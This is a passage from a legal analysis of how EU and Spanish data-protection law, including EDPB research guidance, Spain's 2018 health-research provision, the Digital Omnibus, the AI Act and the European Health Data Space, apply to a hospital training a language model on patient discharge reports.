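Article 9(2)(j) lifts the ban for scientific research, again on the basis of EU or national law. A hospital therefore cannot rely on Article 9(2)(j) alone and must also identify such a law, which must be proportionate and contain specific measures to protect people. According to the EDPB, the hospital must show that the law covers the intended use and that it has taken the measures the law requires. It may have to take further measures if the project creates risks the legislators did not anticipate. Many research laws predate language models that can memorise patient data, so training such a model may well create such risks.

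The EDPB gives examples of these laws from Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Iceland, Italy and Sweden, and adds the regulation on the European Health Data Space. It says that the list is incomplete and that it has not reviewed the laws. Spain is not on the list but has its own research provision.

Any research use must also comply with Article 89, which requires safeguards and emphasises data minimisation. Researchers must use anonymous data if that would serve the purpose. If they need personal data, they should pseudonymise it where the research allows. Training the invented hospital's model doesn't require patients' real names or card numbers, so the hospital could hardly justify using the unaltered reports. It could more easily justify keeping the mention of the fire at the care home, which is medically relevant.

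### What the EDPB counts as research

Under Recital 159, scientific research should be interpreted broadly to include technological development, demonstration and privately funded work. But the EDPB considers that the special rules cover only research that is "genuinely scientific". It proposes six factors and presumes that a project with all six is scientific research. If a project lacks any of them, the controller has to justify why it should still count.

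Two of the EDPB's examples are fairly easy to classify as research or not. In one, an AI start-up works with a university to study bias in generative models. They obtain funding that requires established scientific methods, submit the project to an ethics board and publish a peer-reviewed paper. This is research even though the start-up may use the results commercially. In the other, which is not research, a retailer's own marketing staff analyse its online customers' purchases to plan its marketing, and nobody outside the company sees the results.

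A hospital's AI project can fall between them. The table shows how the six factors apply to two versions of the invented hospital's plan. In the first, the hospital and a university study whether fine-tuning a model on local reports stops it from leaving drugs out of its summaries. In the second, the hospital gives the same reports to a software company to build a summarising product.

| What the EDPB looks for | The study | The product |
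|---|---|---|
| A systematic method, for example a research plan | A written protocol with a planned comparison against an unadapted model | Engineers adjust the model until pilot users like it |
| Ethical standards | An ethics committee reviews the protocol | The company makes only its own checks |
| Verifiable results, open to criticism | The team publishes its methods, results and failures | The company keeps the tests confidential |
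| Independent, qualified researchers | Researchers choose the methods and may publish what they find | Sales targets determine what the engineers test |
| An aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing | Finding out how to make summaries safer in any hospital | Selling the software |
| A possible contribution to knowledge, or a novel use of it | An open question about local training data | A known method applied to a new customer's reports |

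The software could run the same calculations in both versions. The legal difference comes from how people organise the work, so the hospital has to decide how to organise it before training starts. A company could also improve its legal position by changing the project itself, since a business can do research and still keep trade secrets. But it cannot sensibly build the product first and commission a paper afterwards.

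### From a study to a tool on the wards

If the study succeeds, the doctors may want to keep the model. The EDPB's start-up example shows that research results may have commercial uses. But if the model still contains patients' data, using it on the wards means processing those data for a purpose other than research. The EDPB requires a compatibility test for that change of purpose, and the hospital would also need a legal ground and an Article 9 exception for the new use.

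An anonymous model would avoid this problem, so the memorisation tests help determine whether a product developed from a lawful study would also be lawful. A hospital that postpones the tests until after the study may have a useful model that it isn't permitted to use.

The EDPB discusses a similar case. A private institute collects social-media posts written in a dialect to study how people use the dialect. It then uses the posts to develop an app that helps people spell the dialect, so that it can study how their writing improves. The EDPB treats the app as further research because it serves another study. It does not discuss what would happen if the institute sold the app.

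### Criticism of the six factors

McCann FitzGerald's law firm commentary, *What counts as ‘scientific research’ under the GDPR?*, points out that the EDPB requires "genuine" scientific activity despite the broad wording of Recital 159. In a consultation response, *EDPB Draft Guidelines comments*, Adamczuk (2026) fears that the EDPB's factors could become a de facto legal definition that excludes industrial development, AI research and citizen science, and wants the EDPB to state that they are illustrative, not cumulative.

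The draft already lets a project qualify without meeting all six factors, so they are not formally cumulative, but Adamczuk's worry is reasonable in practice. A hospital data protection officer approving the use of 100,000 patients' reports will prefer a project that qualifies for the presumption to one that needs a special argument. Small hospitals that improve their own software may have no ethics committee experienced with such projects and no plan to publish.

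A much looser test seems less workable. If technological development were enough without any scientific method or openness, both versions in the table would pass, and companies could use the research exception for nearly any medical product.

Bioethicists in Toulouse annotated the draft in UNESCO Chair E2S's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). They asked how the factors relate to the definition of research in the Digital Omnibus, and why the EDPB refers to a proposal that nobody has adopted. The Commission had proposed adding this definition to the GDPR, but by March, according to EDRi, the Council's first draft appeared to have removed it.

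### Reusing records that doctors wrote for treatment

Under Article 5, research is presumed to be compatible with the original purpose, so the hospital does not have to carry out the test required for other new purposes. That test covers, among other things, how closely the purposes are linked and how the change could affect patients. The presumption also applies if the hospital gives the reports to an independent institute for the institute's own research, so neither has to carry out the test.

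The presumption of compatibility does not by itself make the processing lawful. Recital 50 says that compatible processing needs no separate legal basis, and the EDPB accepts that a controller can often keep its original Article 6 ground, particularly if that was the public interest or legitimate interests. But the controller still has to check that the ground suits the research, and reusing it is difficult if it was consent to something else or a narrow legal obligation, such as a duty to keep medical records.

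Even if training is compatible with the purpose for which the hospital collected the data, the hospital still needs an exception to Article 9's ban on using health data that covers the training. If it relied on the care exception when it wrote the reports, it will normally need the research exception or explicit consent to train on them.

According to the EDPB, the research rules can also cover preparing data before the research, which includes finding, extracting, filtering and labelling relevant data and anonymising or pseudonymising them, provided that these steps have a clear scientific aim. The hospital in the example could therefore rely on the research provision to de-identify reports for the study, but not for the product.

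The privacy think tank CIPL (2026) welcomed this treatment of preparatory work, but warned that interpreting personal data too strictly could discourage researchers from adopting technologies that protect privacy. The warning is fair, although pseudonymisation does give hospitals some legal relief.

Researchers may keep personal data after a project for as long as they need it to verify the results, for example during peer review. They may keep the data longer for future research if they can say what kind of research. "Language models for clinical documentation" might be specific enough, but the EDPB rejects storing data for unspecified research. The hospital would also have to review regularly whether it still needs the training set and in what form.

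### Consent, broad and dynamic

Explicit consent under Article 9(2)(a) does not depend on a research law, and it can cover a commercial product if the hospital explains this honestly. Being a patient does not in itself prevent someone from consenting freely, according to the EDPB, but a severe physical or mental illness may. The hospital cannot make treatment conditional on agreement to unrelated research. If there is real doubt that people are free to refuse, the hospital should use another legal ground.

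Asking for consent to use 100,000 existing reports can damage the model by leaving complicated stays underrepresented in the training data. Suppose 20,000 of the reports describe complicated stays and 80,000 describe simple ones. If half the patients with simple stays agree but only a fifth of those with complicated stays do, because many are too ill to reply, the hospital gets 40,000 simple reports and 4,000 complicated ones. Complicated stays fall from 20% of the collection to 9%, although these are the stays for which doctors most need a reliable summary. The response rates are invented, but any similar difference would have the same effect.

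Consent works better for reports that the hospital has not yet written. Since nobody can list every future project when a patient is admitted, the EDPB allows broad consent to an area of research. The area needs limits that patients can understand, as with cancer research or genetic research aimed at better treatments. Consent to "scientific research" in general is not enough.

In one of the EDPB's examples, several university hospitals ask patients for broad consent to research in a specified range of medical disciplines. The hospitals can collect research data from a patient's treatment for up to five years, and must then ask again before adding new data. They may use the data they already have for a longer stated period. An ethics committee must approve each project, and the hospitals list every project on a website and send details to patients who subscribe to a newsletter. These measures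 make up for the vagueness of the original consent.

Dynamic consent means asking people again for each new project or stage once its purpose is known. It suits long studies in which researchers are in regular contact with participants. A hospital can combine dynamic and broad consent. For example, it can ask patients for broad consent to research on clinical documentation, then ask again before doing something they would not expect, which would probably include selling a model that contains their data.

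Consent to take part in a study, which medical ethics may require, is separate from consent to the processing of personal data. A patient can give both on one form if the form clearly distinguishes them. An old signed research-ethics form may not meet the GDPR's conditions for consent, so a hospital relying on such forms has to check what patients agreed to.

Patients can withdraw consent at any time. The hospital's earlier use of their data remains lawful, but it must stop using the data and, unless another legal ground applies, delete or anonymise them. Deleting a nurse's report from a folder is simple, but if the report has been used to train a model that can reproduce it, the hospital may have to retrain the model, which makes consent an unreliable basis for the project.

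### Telling patients

Even if the hospital does not need consent, Article 13(3) requires it to tell patients about the new purpose before training starts. The EDPB wants the hospital to give patients enough time to consider the consequences and use their rights, taking into account how sensitive the data are, so a notice posted on its website the evening before training would be too late.

The hospital should contact patients individually if it can. If it lacks contact details but has names or identity numbers, it should make reasonable efforts to find them. The EDPB accepts indirect notice, such as posters in health centres, local newspapers and messages through patient associations, only if those efforts fail or would be disproportionate. It also warns controllers not to knowingly delete contact details when they expect to do research later. A hospital usually has its patients' addresses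 or telephone numbers, so it would find it hard to rely on indirect notice for recent reports.

An institute that receives the reports has a separate duty to inform patients under Article 14 if the reports are personal data in its hands. More exceptions are available to it because it did not collect the data from the patients. It need not inform them individually if that would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the research. Large numbers of patients, outdated contact details and data more than ten years old help to show disproportionate effort. The EDPB interprets the exceptions narrowly and does not accept them where the institute can easily and lawfully obtain many of the contact details.

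Cooperation is usually simpler. In an example close to the invented case, a university studies patients with lasting symptoms after COVID-19 using coded records from specialised health centres. The centres have the patients' contact details, so they can send patients the university's information with their own, along with a link to a page about the study.

### Erasure and objection

Patients can ask a hospital to erase their data in certain situations, such as when they have withdrawn their consent or the hospital no longer needs the data. Article 17 makes an exception for research only if erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it, and the controller has adopted appropriate safeguards.

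Before training, the hospital's case for the exception seems weak, because removing the nurse's report from 100,000 would hardly damage the study unless it concerned her rare disease and only a handful of patients had it. After training, the hospital has a better argument, since erasing her data from the model could mean repeating the work. Relying on that argument would still be risky, because the right to erasure would mean very little if hospitals could defeat requests just by training quickly.

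Patients can also object to research for reasons related to their particular situation. Article 21(6) lets a controller refuse if the controller needs the data for a task in the public interest. In its executive summary, the EDPB extends this to private interests that coincide with a public interest, which could help a private hospital studying medication errors. National law can further restrict several rights if exercising them would seriously impair the research. It can also expand these rights, for example by giving patients an unconditional right to object.

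The hospital could avoid most of these disputes by sending its notice two or three months before training and letting anyone opt out without giving a reason. If 3% did so, it would still have 97,000 reports. This gives patients more than the GDPR requires, but it takes far less work than arguing about one patient's contribution to a finished model.

### The impact assessment

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before anyone processes health data on a large scale, which includes processing 100,000 discharge reports. The hospital has to describe the project, explain why it needs the data, assess the risks to patients and set out its countermeasures. The risks here include names that the de-identification software misses, patients whom readers could recognise from their stories, and reports that the model might reproduce. If a high risk remains after the countermeasures,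 the hospital must consult the data-protection authority before it starts.

The assessment is also a sensible place to record why the project counts as research. Before the first training run, the hospital can still change the protocol, remove unusual reports or choose a safer training method.

### Legitimate interests in the Digital Omnibus

The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would add a new Article 88c confirming that developers can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, and an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data left in training sets. The European Parliament has yet to settle its position on the proposal.

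Member states explicitly opposed Article 88c in a draft dated 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By October the provision had returned as Article 88bis. KIberblick reports that the balancing test would remain under the Council's position. Safeguards and the ordinary right to object would apply to AI processing on any legal ground.

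noyb's *AI* (2026), an article from the privacy organisation founded by Max Schrems, describes the change as "digital expropriation". noyb argues that companies' commercial interests would automatically outweigh people's rights. The provision would cover data that people entered decades ago, and people who were never customers of an AI company. noyb also says that the Council's safeguards add nothing, because the articles they refer to already apply. The large American platforms would benefit most, since they hold the most data.

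noyb is right that referring to existing duties creates no new protection. The Council's text is in one respect weaker than the Commission's, which would have given people an unconditional right to object. But noyb and KIberblick disagree about whether anything remains of the balancing test, and that determines how much the law would change. If a company must still weigh its interest against people's rights in each case, the provision mostly confirms current practice, because the EDPB already accepts that legitimate interests can justify training. If the law presumes the result, noyb's objection is much stronger.

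Supporters of the AI provisions think they offer legal certainty, while noyb sees a loophole. Truth on the Market had recommended adopting both provisions, and the Irish minister Helen McEntee defended the October agreement as simplifying the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, written when Article 88c appeared to have failed, was less enthusiastic, concluding that the provision "clarifies, but it does not transform". It pointed out that people rarely expect developers to train on their data, which counts against the developer when its interests are weighed against theirs, and that objecting achieves little once a model has learned from the data.

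Legitimate interests are an Article 6 ground, so a private hospital relying on Article 88bis to train AI on patient records would still need an exception under Article 9. A public hospital could not rely on legitimate interests when performing its tasks.

### Sensitive data left in training sets

The second provision addresses the problem that *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* created for general models. One mention of an illness can bring a whole block of text under the ban, and a developer cannot realistically remove every such mention from billions of web pages. The Commission therefore proposed an exception for developers who try to keep sensitive data out, remove what they find and, if removal would take disproportionate effort, stop the model from revealing it.

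The exception would not help a hospital whose model is meant to learn from descriptions of illness. The Council of the EU's *Presidency revised compromise text on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), prepared for a meeting on 27 May, excludes from it any sensitive data necessary for the purpose of the processing. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that the same draft also excluded data that people enter in prompts.

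The hospital would also fall outside the exception under the October position, even if the negotiators had dropped the May wording. According to KIberblick, sensitive data may be in the training set only incidentally and as a residue, and companies may not collect them on purpose. If a company finds such data, it must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A hospital that selects 100,000 discharge reports is collecting health data deliberately.

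The exception might benefit the company that made the open-weight model the hospital starts from, since the web text used to train it probably contains scattered health information. That could reduce the hospital's worries about whether the company trained the model lawfully, but the exception would not justify the hospital's own fine-tuning.

In the national comments that the Council of the EU compiled in March, Latvia objected to the exception, arguing that special treatment for one technology undermines the GDPR's neutrality between technologies and could fragment the law. A hospital that analysed the same reports with ordinary statistics would not benefit from the exception. The difficulty of cleaning web-scale text is a reason to treat AI developers differently, but it does not apply to a hospital that knows exactly what its files contain.

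### The AI Act's rules on data

The EU's AI Act applies alongside the GDPR. For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. A model that suggests diagnoses would usually be high-risk because it would be a medical device that needs outside assessment. A tool that only shortens text for a doctor to check may not be high-risk, depending on what the hospital or manufacturer says it is for.

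Amendments to the Act have delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Council gave its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the changes have been in force since July.

The Act also contains an exception that lets a developer process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and synthetic or anonymous data would not be enough. The developer has to restrict access to the data, protect them and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The exception originally covered only high-risk systems, but the amendments extended it to others. The invented hospital could use the exception to check whether its model leaves out more information about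 patients from ethnic minorities, but not to train the model on their reports.

The duty to use representative data can conflict with leaving out patients who are easy to recognise. If the hospital excludes patients with rare diseases, it should test the model on those diseases separately and warn doctors where the model's summaries are unreliable.

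## Spanish rules for using patient records in research

The GDPR's research exception applies only in combination with another law. For a Spanish hospital, that is Organic Law 3/2018, Spain's data-protection and digital-rights law, in force since December 2018 (BOE, 2018). Its seventeenth additional provision, which comes after the numbered articles, allows health research on pseudonymised records without patients' consent, under conditions that are much easier to meet with a table of laboratory values than with discharge reports.

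### Consent and reuse in related areas

The first of the provision's two paragraphs lists ten statutes, including the General Health Law of 1986, Law 41/2002 on patient autonomy and Law 14/2007 on biomedical research. It places the health-data processing they regulate under the Article 9 exceptions for substantial public interest, care, public health and research. SESPAS, an association of Spanish public-health societies, explains that the organic law calls for a statute with proper safeguards. Spain had not written a new one, so the provision refers to the existing health laws.

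The second paragraph regulates health research in eight clauses, (a) to (h). Under clause (a), patients or their legal representatives can consent to research in general areas linked to a medical or research speciality. Respiratory medicine clearly qualifies, but a hospital asking for consent to research on "clinical documentation" would have to argue that this is a research speciality.

Clause (b) lets health authorities and public institutions responsible for public-health surveillance carry out studies without consent in exceptionally serious situations, such as an epidemic. It does not cover a hospital's project to improve its discharge summaries.

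Clause (c) lets researchers reuse data from patients who consented to a particular purpose, as long as the new research is in an area scientifically related to the original study. If the nurse had joined a study of rare lung diseases, researchers could probably reuse her data to predict which patients will need oxygen at home. A model that summarises every kind of hospital stay has much less to do with lung disease.

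Reuse under clause (c) requires a favourable report from an ethics committee. The research centre must also publish the information required by Article 13 GDPR in an easily accessible place on its website and notify participants electronically that it has done so. Participants who cannot get online can ask for the information in another format. The clause is of little use to the hypothetical hospital, because it wrote its 100,000 reports to treat patients and never asked them to consent to a study.

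A transitional provision has a similar rule for data lawfully collected before the law took effect. It makes more sense as an additional option than as a ban on using older records without consent, and the rule on pseudonymised data has no cut-off date. A cautious lawyer might still question whether hospitals can use older records without consent, because the transitional provision mentions only data that patients gave with consent.

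### Pseudonymised data without consent

Clause (d) makes it lawful to use pseudonymised personal data for health research and does not mention consent. Together with clauses (f) and (g), it sets these conditions:

- **Separation:** the people who pseudonymise the data and keep the means of re-identification must be technically and functionally separate from the research team.
- **A promise:** the researchers must expressly undertake to keep the data confidential and not to carry out any re-identification.
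- **Security:** specific measures must prevent re-identification and access by outsiders.
- **Ethics review:** the research ethics committee must report on the project beforehand. If there is no committee, the data protection officer does this or, failing that, a qualified expert.
- **Impact assessment:** where Article 35 GDPR or the data-protection authority requires an assessment, it must specifically cover the risk of re-identification.
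- **Research standards:** the project must meet quality standards and, where relevant, international guidelines on good clinical practice.

Functional separation means that different people create the codes and train the model, so two systems with different logins are not enough if the same analyst does both jobs.

Clause (g) requires only a prior report from the committee, whereas clause (c) requires a favourable one. A hospital could therefore argue that a negative report does not stop research on pseudonymised data, but relying on that argument would be unwise, because the hospital would have to defend the project to the data-protection authority against its own committee's advice. Since December 2019, clause (h) has required these committees to include a data protection officer or another GDPR expert.

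The EDPB gives a contractual promise not to re-identify patients little weight as evidence that data are anonymous. Clause (d) instead makes the promise a condition for using data that remain personal. Taken literally, a ban on "any" re-identification would also stop researchers from trying to re-identify patients in their own data to test how well the data are protected, so the hospital should assign those tests to the people who hold the key.

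Clause (d) allows re-identification if the research reveals a real and specific danger to someone's health or safety, or a serious threat to their rights, or if re-identification is needed to ensure adequate care. Re-identification must happen at the source of the data. For example, a university researcher who spots a suspicious scan that nobody followed up would send the patient's code to the hospital, which would identify the patient.

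Clause (e) allows exceptions to the rights of access, correction, restriction and objection. It lists three situations: the patient makes the request to researchers who use anonymised or pseudonymised data, the request concerns the research results, and the research serves an essential public interest such as state security. For other important public interests, a statute must expressly provide for the exception. The clause leaves unclear whether one situation is enough or all three must apply. If all three are required, hardly any hospital study would qualify. The hospital should not plan on refusing requests, especially as it can use its own key to find a patient's report.

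### How the older health laws fit in

Law 41/2002 governs access to the clinical history, the file of documents about a patient's care. Under Article 16.3, anyone who uses it for research or teaching must keep identifying data separate from clinical data, so that as a general rule the patient remains anonymous, unless the patient has consented to leaving the two together. The 2018 reform added an exception for research under the seventeenth additional provision, and a new Article 105 bis of the General Health Law also refers to that provision. A hospital that wants to study its reports therefore starts from the 2018 rules under either law.

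Article 16.3 uses "anonymity" in an older and looser sense than the GDPR's concept of anonymous data. Separating the nurse's name from her diagnosis satisfies Article 16.3, but data-protection law still applies to her report.

Law 14/2007 covers research that involves invasive procedures, biological samples, biobanks, genetic analyses or genetic data. It generally requires consent. In exceptional cases, Article 58.2 allows researchers to use coded or identified samples without consent if the ethics committee agrees and obtaining consent is impossible or would take unreasonable effort.

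An ordinary discharge report is not a biological sample, so a study of such reports mostly falls outside Law 14/2007. But some reports contain genetic test results, and it is not entirely clear whether clause (d) replaces the consent rule for those results. The hospital could remove them before training or ask its ethics committee to consider them separately. Removing them would be simpler, but the model would not learn to summarise genetic findings.

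### Two opinions from Catalonia

The Catalan data-protection authority, which supervises Catalonia's public hospitals in place of the AEPD, interpreted the provision soon after it took effect. Its first opinion on it was CNS 15/2019, *Dictamen en relación con la consulta de un centro sanitario* (Autoridad Catalana de Protección de Datos, 2019). A health centre that used its own patients' data for research had asked whether clause (d) gave it a legal basis independent of consent and, if so, whether it could do the research without consent.

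In May 2019, the Catalan authority concluded that clause (d) can supply the national law that the research exception requires, and that the Article 6 ground can be a public-interest task or legitimate interests. It also cited an EDPB opinion on clinical trials, according to which consent may be a poor legal basis when participants are ill or depend on the institution asking for it.

It warned that compatibility with the original purpose is not automatic, because it depends on the safeguards, and that the centre must complete its impact assessment before it pseudonymises the data. A hospital that de-identifies 100,000 reports before applying to its ethics committee has therefore done things in the wrong order.

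The second opinion, the Autoridad Catalana de Protección de Datos' *CNS 18/2019* (2019), answered an association that provides psychiatric and addiction care. The association asked whether "health research" included epidemiological, observational and retrospective studies, and whether it meant private research, as opposed to "public health research" by the authorities.

According to the Catalan authority, the provision covers any health research that needs health data, including observational studies outside Law 14/2007. Subject matter separates public-health research from other health research, so private organisations can do either. This reading helps the invented hospital, whose project would be a retrospective study of existing reports. The authority also repeated the Article 29 Working Party's restriction of "research" to projects that follow the methodological and ethical standards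 of their field.

Both opinions are advisory, and neither mentions AI. They also predate *EDPS v SRB* and treat pseudonymised data as personal regardless of who holds them. A hospital that keeps the key must still treat the data as personal, so the judgment does not change the opinions' conclusions for the hospital.

### What the AEPD has covered

The AEPD has dealt with related questions. In a 2018 legal report, written before the organic law, it concluded that the GDPR left Spain's rules on biomedical research in place and allowed a more flexible interpretation of consent. Its 2020 guide to AI treats training as a stage of processing that needs a legal ground. It adds that distributing a model can count as disclosing personal data if the model contains such data or someone can extract them from it. In 2022 the AEPD approved a code of conduct from Farmaindustria, the drug-industry association,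 on clinical research and monitoring medicines for side effects.

No published decision by the AEPD or a Spanish court seems to have settled whether a hospital may train a language model on clinical notes under clause (d). A hospital therefore has to rely on the wording of the law, the Catalan opinions and the EDPB's guidance.

### When names are inside the text

Clause (d) assumes that the hospital can remove the identifying information and store it separately, but in a discharge report that information is part of the sentences. Even if software finds 99% of the direct identifiers, a researcher who reads 200 of the invented hospital's reports will find about 19 that still contain at least one. The law does not make clear whether the hospital has then failed to keep the information separate.

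On a strict reading, a report that contains the patient's full name is not pseudonymised, because a reader needs no additional information to attribute it to the patient. A more lenient reading relies on clause (f), which requires measures "aimed at" keeping identifying data from researchers but does not require them to work perfectly. The promise not to re-identify anyone also implies that researchers might sometimes be able to.

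The lenient reading is more practical, since the strict one would exclude almost any large collection of free text. The hospital would still need good software under the lenient reading. It should state in the impact assessment how many names it expects the software to miss, and require researchers to stop and report any name they find.

The rule also affects who can prepare the data. Annotators see the names they mark, and engineers see names when they tune the de-identification software on real reports. Both should be grouped with the people who hold the key and should not move to the training team.

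Separation is harder to maintain when the research team includes doctors. A lung specialist who treated the nurse can probably open her original record at any time, which weakens the separation if the specialist also reads the coded reports. But a team without doctors may miss a dangerous omission in a summary. The hospital could have its own specialists design the study and have doctors from elsewhere, with no access to its record system, judge the summaries.

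### With a university partner

Suppose the hospital and a public university want to find out whether fine-tuning on local reports stops a model from leaving drugs out of its summaries. They could proceed as follows:

1. **Ethics committee and impact assessment.** The partners write a protocol that names the people on each side of the separation. The hospital's records department will hold the key, and university researchers will train the model. The partners complete the impact assessment and obtain the committee's report before anyone changes the data.
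2. **Notice.** Clause (d) has no notice rule of its own, so the hospital informs patients under Article 13 GDPR and gives them time to object.
3. **Pseudonymisation.** The records department replaces names and other identifiers, checks a sample by hand, and rewrites or removes reports as recognisable as the nurse's.
4. **Access.** Each researcher signs the undertaking and works on a closed system inside the hospital. The system logs what they open and does not let them export reports.
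5. **Training.** The researchers fine-tune the model and compare it with the unadapted one. They send the records department the code of any patient who may be in danger.
6. **Memorisation tests.** Testers on the records department's side try to extract patients' details. They can compare the model's answers with the original reports, which the researchers must not see.
7. **Release.** If the tests and the training method support a claim that the model is anonymous, the university can publish the weights. Otherwise it publishes the methods and results, and the weights stay in the hospital.

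The last step could disappoint the university, because other researchers cannot fully check a result without the model. The partners could let those researchers run tests on the hospital's system. If the model still contains personal data, clause (d) does not authorise its later use on the wards, because the clause covers only research.

### With a company

Most of the steps stay the same if the partner is a software company. Separation may be easier, because the company's engineers have never had access to the hospital's record system. The main uncertainty is whether building a commercial model counts as health research.

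The company can point out that the organic law does not exclude commercial work. In CNS 18/2019, the Catalan authority accepted privately funded research, with legitimate interests as the legal ground. It also cited an EU definition of public health that includes health-care needs, resources and spending. Under that definition, a study of how to produce safer discharge summaries could concern health even though it tests software rather than a treatment.

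However, the same opinion requires recognised methods and ethical standards, and ordinary product development would also do badly on the EDPB's six factors. Recital 54 GDPR, which the opinion also quotes, warns that processing health data in the public interest should not lead to employers, insurers or banks using the data for other purposes. An insurer later buying a model to assess claims would raise that concern directly.

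On the most defensible interpretation, clause (d) covers a company's study but not its routine product development, even when both use the same reports. The contract should therefore let the researchers publish unfavourable results. If the company refuses, the hospital has good reason to doubt that the project is research.

A public hospital must also justify giving data to a private firm. The organic law's tenth additional provision allows public bodies to share data this way if the people concerned consent or the firm has a legitimate interest that outweighs theirs. This helps establish the Article 6 ground but does not lift the ban on using health data, so the hospital must still meet every condition of clause (d).

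The company will probably want to take the weights at the end. Following the AEPD's guide, the hospital should treat this as a possible disclosure of patient data. It can keep the weights on its own system until the memorisation tests finish, and agree with the company in advance what happens if the model fails those tests. Without such an agreement, the company may have paid for a model it cannot lawfully sell.

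If the company only wants a product, the hospital should not describe the work as a study. It would have to rely on explicit consent or truly anonymous data instead.

### The National Health Data Space and regional programmes

A single hospital may have too few patients with a rare disease to train or test a model. Spain's National Health Data Space is meant to combine data from across the public health system. BOE's *Resolución de 2 de diciembre de 2025, de la Subsecretaría* (2025) describes it as a platform for storing, processing and analysing clinical, administrative and epidemiological data, with support for research and AI. It has a budget of €100 million from the EU's recovery fund. A progress report by the Ministerio de Sanidad (2026) lists it among six digital-health plans worth €893 million in total.

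The government presented the platform on 29 January 2026 (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, *El Gobierno abre el Espacio Nacional de Datos de Salud*, 2026). The Spanish medicines agency had already agreed to help integrate its databases. One of them, BIFAP, contains electronic records from primary care and is open to public-sector researchers who study the safety and effectiveness of medicines. Another, FEDRA, holds reports of suspected adverse reactions. The agreement, which could be extended, ran until 30 June 2026, when the EU funding period for such projects ended.

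The platform provides technology but does not exempt researchers from the GDPR, so those who use pseudonymised records on it still have to meet the conditions of clause (d).

Catalonia has had its own programme, PADRIS, since 2017. The region's health-assessment agency, AQuAS, links data from the public health system and supplies de-identified extracts for approved projects at public research centres, public universities and the public health network. PADRIS replaced an earlier plan called VISC+, which the regional government abandoned after critics objected that companies could profit from patients' data. PADRIS might be a good source of coded data for comparison for the invented hospital, but the hospital would still need its own discharge reports to teach a model how its doctors write.

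Other regions are also writing rules. Redacción Médica's *Cantabria se adelanta a la sanidad digital con una ley* (2026) reported in September that Cantabria was moving ahead with a digital-health law. El Español's *Galicia regulará el uso de datos sanitarios* (2026) reported on 30 November that Galicia also plans to regulate the use of health data. Patients there would be able to add data from devices such as smartwatches, and researchers would have access to information described as confidential and anonymous. Galicia could make statistics anonymous, but hardly complete patient histories.

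### The stalled digital health bill

A national law could settle some of these questions. In September 2025 the health ministry opened a consultation on a digital health bill, with comments due by 20 October, according to La Moncloa's *Health prepares law to regulate the use of big data in research* (2025). The consultation paper, Ministerio de Sanidad's *Consulta Pública previa sobre el Anteproyecto de Ley de Salud Digital* (2025), proposed adapting Spanish law to the European Health Data Space. The bill would also regulate a nationwide digital clinical history and the use of digital technology in care.

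A year later, the ministry was still drafting the law. On 17 September 2026, the health secretary, Javier Padilla, indicated that the text had not yet gone to a public hearing, according to Europa Press's *Sanidad ultima el anteproyecto de la Ley de Salud Digital* (2026). The ministry promised that the law would cover the ethical and secure use of clinical data for science.

Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez then called an early general election for 29 November. Parliament dissolved, and the health bills already before it have to start again under the next government, according to Europa Press' *La reforma del Estatuto Marco y la ley que prohibiría fumar* (2026). The digital health bill had not yet reached parliament. Redacción Médica's *La sanidad privada pide retomar la Ley de Salud Digital* (2026) reports that in October IDIS, a foundation representing private health care, called the law essential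 and asked for work on it to resume.

El Español reported that Sánchez's Socialists lost the election and that he resigned as party leader. Under Spanish law, the outgoing government cannot send bills to parliament. A new government can take up the ministry's draft or write another.

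## Access to records under the European Health Data Space

From March 2029, researchers and companies will have a route to patient records whether or not Spain passes a digital health law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) created this route when it set up the European Health Data Space (EHDS). Much of the regulation is about patients seeing their own records and doctors exchanging them. Chapter IV covers secondary use, which means using health data for purposes other than the one they were collected for. Training AI is one of the purposes it allows.

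### One project under three national laws

Suppose the invented hospital wants to train a model to detect the nurse's lung disease early from doctors' notes. The hospital has only three patients with this rare disease, so it looks for partners in France and Germany.

The Spanish hospital can rely on clause (d) of the 2018 law. A French hospital that wants to study existing records without consent usually has to declare that its project follows one of the CNIL's standard methodologies. If none fits, it needs the CNIL's authorisation, and a national committee first reviews the project's scientific and ethical merits. Under Germany's Health Data Use Act of 2024, a German hospital can study its own records, normally in pseudonymised form, without such a declaration or authorisation, but it generally cannot pass them to an outside partner on the same basis. Each hospital could therefore lawfully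 do research alone, but pooling their records would require three legal analyses and perhaps consent from the German patients.

MyBusinessFuture's *EHDS is law* gives an illustrative example of a drug company that spent months negotiating for data from a single university hospital. The EHDS should produce actual measurements, because the authorities that run it must report every two years how many applications they refused and the average number of days between an application and access.

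The EHDS regulation addresses differences between countries by supplying the EU law that several exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR require, including the research exception. According to Recital 52, it also stops member states from adding their own conditions, such as consent, to secondary use under the EHDS. They may still adopt stricter measures for genetic and other molecular data, biobanks and wellness apps.

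Data can still be shared under existing contractual and administrative arrangements, which Article 1(8) leaves unchanged. The hypothetical hospital can still study its own 100,000 reports with a university under Spanish law without applying through the EHDS.

### Which data hospitals must supply

The duties fall on "health data holders", which include hospitals, care homes, health researchers and companies that develop medical products or wellness apps. Individuals and microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff and a small turnover, are exempt unless national law includes them, so the duties would not normally apply to a village doctor who works alone.

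Article 51 lists seventeen categories of data, starting with electronic health records. Discharge reports are covered even though they are prose, since Recital 56 mentions free text among the formats that holders can supply. DG SANTE's *Frequently Asked Questions on the European Health Data Space* (2026), which gives the preliminary views of the European Commission's health department, adds that the duty extends to data collected before the rules apply, so the hospital's old reports are included.

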